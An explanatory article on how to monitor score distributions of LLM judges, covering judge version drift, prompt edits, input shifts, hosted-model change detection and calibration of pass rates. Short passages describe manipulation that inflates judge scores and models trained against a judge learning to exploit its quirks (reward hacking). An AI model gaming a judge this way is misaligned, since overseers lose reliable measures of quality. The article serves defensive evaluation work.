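# Monitoring the score distributions of LLM judges for drift and manipulation

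## What is an LLM judge, and what can move its scores?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that someone has prompted or trained to score or compare outputs. These outputs usually come from another AI system, and might be a chatbot's answers, a generated summary, or an agent's handling of a refund. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because a program that checks for one exact answer fails on tasks with many acceptable ones. Many teams track the scores over time to measure how good their product is. But other things also affect the scores, so the scores are a reliable measure of quality only while those things stay the same.

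### What goes in and what comes out

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on judges, represents a judge as a function, R = P_θ(X_n, C), where X_n is the n items under evaluation, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps a few graded examples), θ is the model's parameters and R is the result. The result is an absolute score or label when the judge evaluates one item, a preference when it evaluates two, and a ranking when it evaluates more. An earlier survey, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), describes scoring as the most widely adopted of these forms.

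Deployed judges often combine formats. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix, where a language model writes short explanations of why a member might like a title. These judges return a pass or a fail with a written reason. In the customer-support benchmark in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the judge gives five separate scores from 1 to 5, and a threshold rule converts them into a pass or a fail. The judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compares two models' answers to the same prompt and picks one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer through a tie to a strong preference for the other. It compares each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges can favour whichever answer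 comes first.

### Where the scores go

Some judge scores go to dashboards. In the usual arrangement, which Li (2026) describes in *Who Drifted*, a judge scores each interaction, a dashboard tracks the rolling mean, and the system pages an on-call team when the mean falls. Schools and testing companies keep similar long-run charts of student writing. Sunkavalli (2026) warns in *LLM Judges as Raters* that a new version of the judge can look like a gain or loss in learning on these charts.

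LLM judges also help decide what gets released. In *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026), a panel of LLM judges scores the outputs of fraud and anti-money-laundering software against a rubric written by investigators before a new prompt, model or serving configuration goes live. In Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a build that meets every threshold is promoted to release, one that falls below 70% of any threshold is rolled back, and anything in between is held for an engineer. Maiorano's gate used measured quantities such as response time and the share of answers with cited evidence, with an LLM judge only as a cross-check. The gate and the judge agreed little better than chance (Cohen's κ of 0.13), partly because a judge that reads only the response text has no information about response time or routing errors. Netflix applies its gate to individual texts.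 An explanation that fails is returned to the generator with the judge's reason, and the system drops it after three failed retries.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running automated evaluations on every change to an agent and every model upgrade, then monitoring the agent in production, where there is no ground truth to grade against.

Leaderboards rank models by judges' preferences, so a small change in a model's score can change its rank when other models have similar scores. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) ran the same Arena-Hard judge three times on the same answers, and the model under test ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

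The last use is to train the model being judged. In reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, the judge's verdict can be the reward. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge reads a query, an output and one criterion, and answers true or false. A "true" adds a fixed weight to the reward. The trained model can then learn to exploit any quirk in the judge.

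### The score distribution

The score distribution is the share of items that receive each score over a stated period, such as a day or a week. For period t it can be written as

P_t(s) = Σ_x P_t(x) · J_t(s|x)

Here x is a judged item, meaning a task and a system's output for it. P_t(x) is the share of items in period t that are x, and J_t(s|x) is the probability that the judge used in that period gives x the score s. The sum runs over all items.

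J_t has to be a probability because a judge can give the same response different scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, with ordinary random sampling. The most consistent judges gave their most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Turning the randomness setting to zero does not eliminate the variation. Yorke did this with a fixed version of GPT-4.1, and an unchanged rerun still changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts.

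Each of the formula's two factors can change for more than one reason. If we split the item x into its task q and its output y, so that P_t(x) = P_t(q) · P_t(y|q), we can locate four causes of change in the formula.

Judge drift is a change in J_t, which means the same item now receives different scores. The provider may have updated the model, or someone may have edited the prompt. Sunkavalli found that all five version changes in an essay-grading study shifted the judge's severity, its general tendency to score lower than a reference (the opposite is leniency). The numerical scale is also part of J_t, since Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* that changing only the range and spacing of the permitted numbers changes the scores.

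System drift is a change in P_t(y|q) that alters true quality. The same tasks arrive, but the product handles them better or worse than before. This is the change a quality dashboard is meant to show.

Input shift is a change in P_t(q), the mix of tasks, users or languages. Kong and colleagues list changes in Netflix's catalogue and membership among the reasons its judges need upkeep. Such a shift can move the average score even if neither the judge nor the product changes.

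Manipulation raises scores without raising quality, and it can enter through either factor. Someone may add text that the judge rewards to an output, which changes P_t(y|q), or tamper with the judge's instructions, which changes J_t. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality, plus a bias term for features such as length or flattery, plus noise. An output can therefore score higher because it is better or because manipulation has raised the bias term. Training against a judge can also raise the bias term, and with it the scores, without anyone intending it.

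For two periods, 0 and 1, the change in the distribution splits exactly into two sums:

P_1(s) − P_0(s) = Σ_x [P_1(x) − P_0(x)] · J_0(s|x) + Σ_x P_1(x) · [J_1(s|x) − J_0(s|x)]

The first sum comes from changes in the items and the second from changes in the judge. A dashboard plots only their total, so a team needs additional data to separate them, such as new scores for a fixed set of items. The first sum is zero for that set because the items don't change.

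### One mean, several causes

Suppose a judge scores on a 1–5 scale and the incoming items are half easy and half hard. Easy items average 4 and hard items average 3, so the overall mean is 3.5. One week the overall mean rises to 3.7.

The mix may have moved to 70% easy and 30% hard, since 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7. The judge may have become 0.2 points more lenient on everything. Or someone may have manipulated 10% of the items to gain 2 points each, which adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The table shows the full distributions for a case where every easy item starts at exactly 4 and every hard item at exactly 3. In this case, the lenient judge gives one item in five an extra point, and the manipulated items are all hard ones that go from 3 to 5, since an easy item can't gain 2 points on a scale that stops at 5.

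| What changed | Share of easy items | Mean, easy | Mean, hard | Scores of 3 | Scores of 4 | Scores of 5 | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Input mix | 70% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Judge leniency | 50% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.7 |
| Manipulation | 50% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.7 |

A product that truly improved by 0.2 points on both kinds of item could produce exactly the "judge leniency" row, so the same number has four possible explanations, and the product improved in only one of them.

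The full score distribution helps narrow down the cause of a change but doesn't always identify it. In this example, an input shift alone produces no 5s, so the appearance of 5s is evidence against that explanation. Leniency and manipulation produce the same overall histogram, and only splitting the scores by difficulty distinguishes them.

All three weeks have the same mean, but they also differ in how many items pass. If a release gate passes every item that scores 4 or more, the pass rate rises from 50% to 70% under the new mix but only to 60% under the lenient judge or the manipulation.

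### What a mean leaves out

An average score can hide a rise in ties. Yorke compared Arena-Hard's default instructions, which ask the judge to reason first, with a shorter set that asks only for the verdict and drops some other guidance. With the shorter set, the aggregate score fell by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, which on a leaderboard would look like a slightly weaker model. But the main change was that the judge picked a winner less often. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, while only 4% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

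Judges also often give tied scores when they score responses one at a time. Girrbach and colleagues took pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had preferred one, and had other judges score each response alone. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in 42.5%. On a 1–10 scale, ties fell to about 27%.

Much of this comes from scores piling up at the top of the scale. The histograms in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, show that two judges spread their scores across 1–10, while others, especially Qwen3-235B, bunched theirs near 10. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) audited five judges on the answers of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. For correctness, two judges gave the top mark to more than 80% of answers,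 and another gave it to 29%. A judge that gives nearly everything the maximum score has no room to register an improvement, and it may also miss a failure. In the same audit, 35 answers ran on into repeated or unrelated text until they hit the length limit. Four judges marked these answers down for relevance by 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fifth, which gave 99% of all answers the top mark for relevance, scored them 0.979 against 0.992 for the rest, so a chart of its relevance scores would have stayed almost flat despite the obvious fault.

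Missing scores are harder to notice because an average leaves them out. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which documents a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, reports that the judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety questions whatever the answer was. The safety average therefore rested on four questions, and the original results did not show this. Such gaps are rarely random. DeShong and colleagues found that one judge returned no score for at least one metric on 10.4% of answers, mostly for correctness and completeness and more often when the prompt was long. If the missing items are the difficult ones, the mean goes up. In the example above, a judge that stopped scoring four hard items in every seven would also produce 3.7. *JudgeSense* (2026) records every call as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output, and a monitor can similarly treat "no score" as one more value of s.

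Some changes don't show up in the histogram either. Between Yorke's first two unchanged runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. Such changes nearly cancel in any total, so only an item-by-item comparison reveals them. This does little harm when ranking two models, but it matters a good deal to a team that uses the individual verdicts to flag unsafe answers or label training data.

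### What a monitor must do

A monitor first has to detect that something changed. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop and raise an alarm: τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b}. Z_1 to Z_t are the scores so far, W_t is a statistic that grows as they depart from their normal pattern, b is a limit, and τ is the first time W_t exceeds b. Raising b makes false alarms rarer but slows the reaction to real changes, so choosing b means deciding whether false alarms or late detection would be worse.

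After an alarm, the team needs to find the cause, because the right response depends on it. A worse product may call for a rollback, a changed judge for recalibration, a new mix of users for reporting scores separately by group, and manipulation for an investigation. Li points out that a team that guesses wrong may roll back a product that was working well, or dismiss a real decline as a quirk of the judge.

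False alarms have to stay rare over months of checking, which is harder than keeping them rare in a single test. A test with a 5% false alarm rate carries that risk each time it is run, and a dashboard runs it constantly. Li tried a common version, which repeats the test on a rolling window after each new observation. It raised an alarm on 75% of score streams in which nothing had changed.

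## How much do scores change when the judge model or its prompt changes?

The right alarm limit depends on the size of the changes a monitor has to catch, and judge drift can cause large ones. In Sunkavalli's comparison of five pairs of older and newer judges, the average score moved by 2% to 13% of the scale, rising in two pairs and falling in three. Editing a judge's prompt can move scores even further.

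### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen grade 2,377 student essays. Each model graded every essay three times, except one that became unavailable partway through. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had graded every essay. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, and reported both the predictions that held and those that failed.

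The judges graded the same essays, so any difference between their averages comes from the judges. On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. Yet the two correlated almost equally well with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53), and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so subtracting 200 points from every essay's score wouldn't change it. A team choosing a judge therefore can't use its correlation with human scores to tell how severe it is.

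Trained human graders differ much less than LLM judges. On the ASAP essays, the two human graders' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. A span across 11 judges will usually exceed a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' was 8 to 15 times as large. Differences of this size change who passes. With a pass mark of 600 on ENEM, Amazon's Nova Lite would have failed 56% of all the essays even though the human graders passed them.

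The human scores for ENEM came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they are a rough reference for how severe each judge is compared with humans. They don't affect the 219-point gap between judges.

### Five new versions, five shifts

In four of the five pairs, the models were successive versions of one product, and the fifth pair went from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. The table shows the results on the ENEM essays. Weighted kappa measures agreement between two graders, and is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

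| Older and newer judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

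Sunkavalli used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain these shifts. For each essay, the test subtracts the older version's score from the newer version's. If the two versions were equally severe, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs at random, recalculates the average shift for all five pairs and keeps the largest. Repeating this many times shows how big a shift chance alone can produce among five comparisons. All five real shifts exceeded 99% of these chance values.

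If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two terms, its average would fall by 133 points with no change in the writing. That is about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. The previous Sonnet update had raised scores by 45 points, so the shift from one update is a poor predictor of the shift from the next. Random sampling explains little of this. When Sunkavalli lowered the temperature (the randomness setting) from 0.7 to 0, the average changed by at most 9 points for each of the 11 judges tested.

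### Why agreement with humans moved too

Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would shift severity while leaving agreement with human graders unchanged. A team that tracks only agreement would miss this "silent drift." To test the prediction, Sunkavalli measured agreement with weighted kappa and counted a change of less than 0.02 in either direction as no change.

The prediction failed, as none of the five pairs met the standard for "no change". Agreement with the human scores clearly changed in four pairs, and the result for the Llama pair was inconclusive. Agreement fell by 0.11 when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 and rose by 0.15 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. The formula for this version of kappa helps explain the changes, because it weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A judge that becomes harsher on every essay and moves further from the human scores therefore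 loses agreement.

Correlation has no such penalty, and it changed by at most 0.03 across the five pairs. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, it rose slightly while scores fell by 133 points. Sunkavalli's test didn't cover correlation, but these values suggest that a team tracking it would have seen almost no change.

Sunkavalli's second prediction, that correcting for severity would reorder the judges when ranked by their agreement with humans, also failed because the resulting swaps were no larger than chance would produce. The test could detect only swaps larger than about 0.11 in kappa, so smaller effects remain possible. On this evidence, severity matters most when people rely on the score itself, as with a pass mark or a long-run chart.

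### Detecting a shift with 20 essays

A team can test whether a new version of the judge is more severe, even without human labels, by having the old and new versions grade the same fixed set of essays and running a paired t-test. The test shows whether the average difference per essay is further from zero than the scatter of the differences would explain.

Sunkavalli simulated this monitor by repeatedly drawing small sets of essays from the data. With 20 essays, it detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and it raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases where the version had not changed. It detected the 19-point Opus shift less often because the shift was small relative to the noise. The differences per essay had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair, so the average of 20 differences has a standard error of roughly 10 to 23 points (the standard deviation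 divided by √20). With 100 essays, the monitor detected the Opus shift 99% of the time.

Monitoring weighted kappa instead works less well. It requires human scores for the essays, and with 20 essays it detected the large Sonnet shift only 77% of the time. It also doesn't show whether the judge became harsher or more lenient.

The comparison also requires scores from the older version, so a team that hasn't stored that judge's scores on a fixed set of inputs can't make the comparison once the model is unavailable. Sunkavalli had every judge grade 12 fixed "canary" essays at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. Between the Portuguese and English runs, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and closed it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. All 12 canary requests failed, and the study has no English scores for that judge. The failed requests made the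 change easy to notice. A model that kept returning scores but graded differently would have been a harder test of the canaries.

### New versions with frozen weights

All 12 judges ran on Amazon Bedrock, a hosting service, so some of the shifts could have come from the software that serves the models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) removed this uncertainty for three pairs of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They fixed the exact revision of each model and had it score machine learning research proposals based on conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. The proposals included 48 "anchors", including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, and a broader pool of up to 300. Zhang and Yang later added two pairs of models available only through their providers.

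They tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. The table gives the score shifts, measured in standard deviations of each pair's scores. The last column shows the gap between the judge's scores for sound and flawed proposals, also in standard deviations.

| Older and newer judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool | Gap between sound and flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 |
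| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | 3.52 → 3.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient | not scored | 1.78 → 2.12 |

The assumption was wrong. Three of the newer judges were more lenient, and the Gemma shift on the pool was small enough to be chance. The anchors also overstated the shift for Gemma and understated it for GPT. With a threshold of 6 for accepting a proposal, the two GPT versions disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors but on 33% of the pool.

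The most serious problem with Mistral, which its average doesn't show, is that the newer version gave 93% of the pool exactly the same score. The failure was in the last step, turning an assessment into a number. The model still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones.

The highest-ranked proposals also changed between versions, with 37% to 59% of the older version's top 30% missing from the newer version's. Some of this turnover is noise, because a judge's selection also changes when it scores the same proposals twice. Zhang and Yang measured that noise by running every open-weight judge a second time, and found that the version change added 12 to 35 percentage points of turnover beyond it.

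A newer model might score proposals differently because it has more knowledge of the subject. When both versions of Qwen and Gemma were given the same factual notes on each proposal, the gap between the versions' scores shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Irrelevant notes in the same format shrank it by at least as much.

Upgrading the judge model doesn't reliably make it more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges with human labels on four datasets, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of the MiniMax model. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a gain that was still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both came from the step between the two smallest Qwen3 models, which raised accuracy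 from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on the datasets where judges compare pairs of answers.

This result provides little evidence about drift, because Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, not score levels. Accuracy could also stay the same while many individual verdicts changed, just as the totals in Yorke's reruns barely moved despite many changed verdicts.

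### Can a formula convert old scores into new ones?

If a new version only moved the scale, a team could convert its old scores and continue its charts. The simplest conversion is a straight line:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

Zhang and Yang fitted the line's parameters, γ and δ, on 24 anchors for the Qwen and Gemma pairs. They decided beforehand that the line had to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals, and it failed to do so for both pairs. For Qwen, it replaced a gap of 0.18 standard deviations in one direction with a gap of 0.20 in the other. For Gemma, it increased the gap from 0.055 to 0.74, partly because the older version had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range to fit a slope.

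More representative data helped with the average. When Zhang and Yang fitted the line on 80 random proposals from the pool, it met their standard in 77% of trials for Qwen but only 23% for Gemma. Individual scores were harder to correct. Even a line fitted on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far proposals' scores had moved.

Their model of a judge shows why:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

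Here z(x) is a list of assessments of proposal x, such as its soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each assessment counts for version v, b_v is a constant, and g_v turns the total into a score. If only b_v changes, the proposals stay in the same order and old scores can be converted to new ones. If w_v changes, two proposals that used to have the same score can now have different ones, and no formula based only on the old score can reproduce that difference. If g_v becomes nearly flat, almost all proposals receive the same score, as happened with Mistral.

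Gemma's scoring clearly changed when its weights did. The newer version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest. These opposite shifts mostly cancelled out in the average.

In Sunkavalli's essay data, differences in judges' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, and disagreements between judges about particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. Adding or subtracting a constant can correct for severity but not for these disagreements, and correcting scores with human labels has the same limitation.

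Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. If more than half the scores share one value, or the judge barely separates sound items from flawed ones, the team should not deploy it. If the ranking of items has changed by more than rerun noise, the team should re-score its old items or keep the old judge. Converting the scores is enough only if the average alone has moved. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data, and the GPT and DeepSeek pairs are the only independent tests so far. In both cases, the audit correctly found that the judge worked but its average had shifted.

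### What a new prompt does

A model's scores also depend on its prompt. When Zhang and Yang reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning, Mistral-Small 3.2's scores became less concentrated. The share of anchors that received its most common score fell from 90% to 65%, and the spread of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still below the older version's 0.94 with the original wording. The same rewording barely affected the older version. The spread also depended on the task. When the judges reviewed short pieces of code, Mistral-Small 3.2's scores had a normal spread, though they were 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor's.

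Sunkavalli also reworded the grading rubric and checked whether the judges kept their order from most to least severe. About 95% of pairs of judges stayed in the same order with the Portuguese rubric, but only about 78% did with the English one, so some judges that looked harsh under one wording looked lenient under another. Asking for a single overall score instead of five sub-scores made some judges more severe and others less, by up to 0.79 standard deviations.

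*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (Zhu, ICLR 2026 workshop) reports the most extreme result. ChatGPT scored the same eight stored Gemini outputs using three versions of the judging prompt, and the average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10, respectively. A format check appears to explain much of the rise from 0 to 8, since the judge ruled that all eight outputs broke the required three-part structure when it used the first prompt, but that none did when it used the other two.

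Because the result comes from those eight outputs and one pairing of judge and system, it shows that a prompt edit can move an average across the entire scale, but not how often edits do so. A team could also easily confuse a change to the judge with a change to the system, because both can move the average. In the same study, making the instructions to the systems less explicit lowered their average from 7.69 to 2.75 with the judging prompt held fixed. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* recommends never combining scores from different judge versions in one metric.

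Other edits have smaller effects. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation results, reports that changing the prompt or response format changed the AUC of a judge using OpenAI's o3 by about 0.04. AUC is the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, so this is a change in accuracy, not severity. Li used a prompt edit to create judge drift on purpose, giving an unchanged model stricter scoring instructions.

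### How often do hosted models change unannounced?

A team controls its own prompts, but it usually reaches the judge through a provider's online interface (API) and can't see when the provider changes the model but keeps its name. Regularly rerunning a large benchmark would reveal many changes but is expensive. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model write large batches of text and compares features such as vocabulary and sentiment between batches.

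Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it knows. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these values. They fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because other users' requests affect the calculation on a shared server. The method therefore averages several replies and compares two periods with the statistic

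S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|

where ā_i(1) and ā_i(2) are the average log probabilities of token i in each period and n is the number of tokens. In tests on models that the researchers had altered themselves, S could reveal a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the price of GPT-4.1.

They then tracked 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months in 2025. They flagged a change when S between two neighbouring 24-hour windows was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of tracking. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

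Nobody confirmed these 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The strict limits should keep false alarms rare, but they also miss small changes. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

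A second method needs only the model's ordinary replies. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts on which two possible first tokens are nearly tied. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_1 − z_2)/T), where z_1 and z_2 are the model's raw scores for them and T is the temperature. Suppose the two scores are equal and an update moves them 0.02 apart. At a temperature of 1, the ratio becomes 1.02, which is almost impossible to notice. At 0.01, it becomes about 7.4, and one token appears 88% of the time instead of 50%.

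To find such prompts, the method sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. Of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one such prompt. In a separate run, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Anyone still using the old name for a judge would have had a different judge model without knowing it, unless they read the changelog.

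Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The rate for a typical judge remains uncertain because the two studies used different endpoints and limits, and eight is a small number of changes.

### A changed model may still give the same scores

Neither tracking study used its endpoints as judges. Both methods check the first token of the reply to a very short prompt, and both can detect changes that may never affect a grade. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the displayed tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

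Even a full version change can leave scores almost unchanged. On the code-review task, Zhang and Yang found a shift of only 0.08 standard deviations between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, which was indistinguishable from zero. The same replacement had shifted scores on research proposals by 0.33 standard deviations. A tracker that detected the new model would have been correct on both tasks, but only the team scoring research proposals would have had a problem with its scores.

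A tracker that checks how the model answers "x" won't detect an edit to the judge's own prompt, though the edit can change scores. Ordinary variation in a hosted service can also change them. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, repeatedly sent a hosted judge the same requests to rank ten candidates, and the rankings often differed. Agreement between repeats was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days, where 1 means identical rankings. Because agreement was almost the same in both cases, a change in the model probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

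Their candidates were almost indistinguishable in quality, which makes rankings unusually unstable, so results should vary less on most judging tasks. Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server with software designed to give repeatable answers, but the answers were repeatable only when traffic was light. Heavy traffic increased disagreement more than eightfold. A team that re-scores a tracker's fixed items after an alert will therefore see some differences even if the judge's severity has not changed. Scoring those items twice before any alert shows how large the differences normally are.

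## How accurate are judge scores, and does a calibration last?

Even a judge that never changes makes mistakes, so a steady pass rate of 75% doesn't mean that 75% of the outputs are good. Calibration can correct for this. People label a sample of items, and a formula compares their labels with the judge's scores to adjust the judge's average on everything else. The correction works as long as the judge makes the same errors at the same rates. If the judge, the system or the inputs change, an average adjusted with an old correction can be less accurate than the raw one.

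### How often judges agree with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgments collected from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The judges picked the better of two answers on three public benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labeled with an expert's preference or a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items in which the better answer is the objectively correct one. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

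| Benchmark | Raw agreement, worst to best judge | Cohen's κ, worst to best judge |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79% to 85% | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 65% to 96% | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 83% to 96% | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Raw agreement overstates accuracy because some of it would occur by chance. If 85% of a product's answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the human labels 85% of the time and never catches a bad answer. Cohen's κ removes this effect:

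κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random but kept their usual share of each label. For the judge that passes everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.85, so κ is 0.

On RewardBench, chance agreement is about one half, which accounts for most of the gap between the two columns. Chance agreement doesn't fully account for the gap on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues put it at about one third there, so 85% agreement should give a κ of about 0.78, but the judges with 85% agreement had a κ of about 0.5. Ties probably explain the rest. The raw figure leaves out every comparison the expert called a tie, while κ appears to include them. If it does, the judges matched the experts on only about two thirds of all comparisons.

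A judge's accuracy also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 in κ on average, so a small difference in κ could move a judge many places. On JudgeBench the differences were large, and Llama's κ of 0.28 is poor. A team therefore learns little from a public benchmark about a judge's accuracy on its own product.

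*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that some judges' ratings varied so much between runs that they were almost arbitrary, but even a consistent judge can be wrong. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means the same verdicts every time. Yet when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench items, which rerunning the judge on the same inputs would not have revealed.

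### Correcting a pass rate

Correcting the pass rate of a judge that passes or fails each item requires both its sensitivity (q1, the share of good items it passes) and its specificity (q0, the share of bad items it fails). A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because wrongly failing good items lowers the pass rate and wrongly passing bad items raises it.

Let θ be the true share of good items and p the share that the judge passes. The passed items are the good ones that the judge rightly passes plus the bad ones that it wrongly passes:

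p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = θ·(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The formula requires q0 + q1 to be above 1, which means the judge passes good items more often than bad ones.

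If a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.8 passes 75% of items, the formula gives θ = 0.55 / 0.7 = 0.786, so the true share of good items is almost four points higher than the pass rate. The judge wrongly fails 7.9% of all items and wrongly passes 4.3%.

The size and direction of this error depend on θ. For the same judge, the pass rate is correct when two thirds of the items are good, too high when fewer are good, and too low when more are. Raw pass rates also understate every change in quality, because p moves by only q0 + q1 − 1 = 0.7 points for each point that θ moves.

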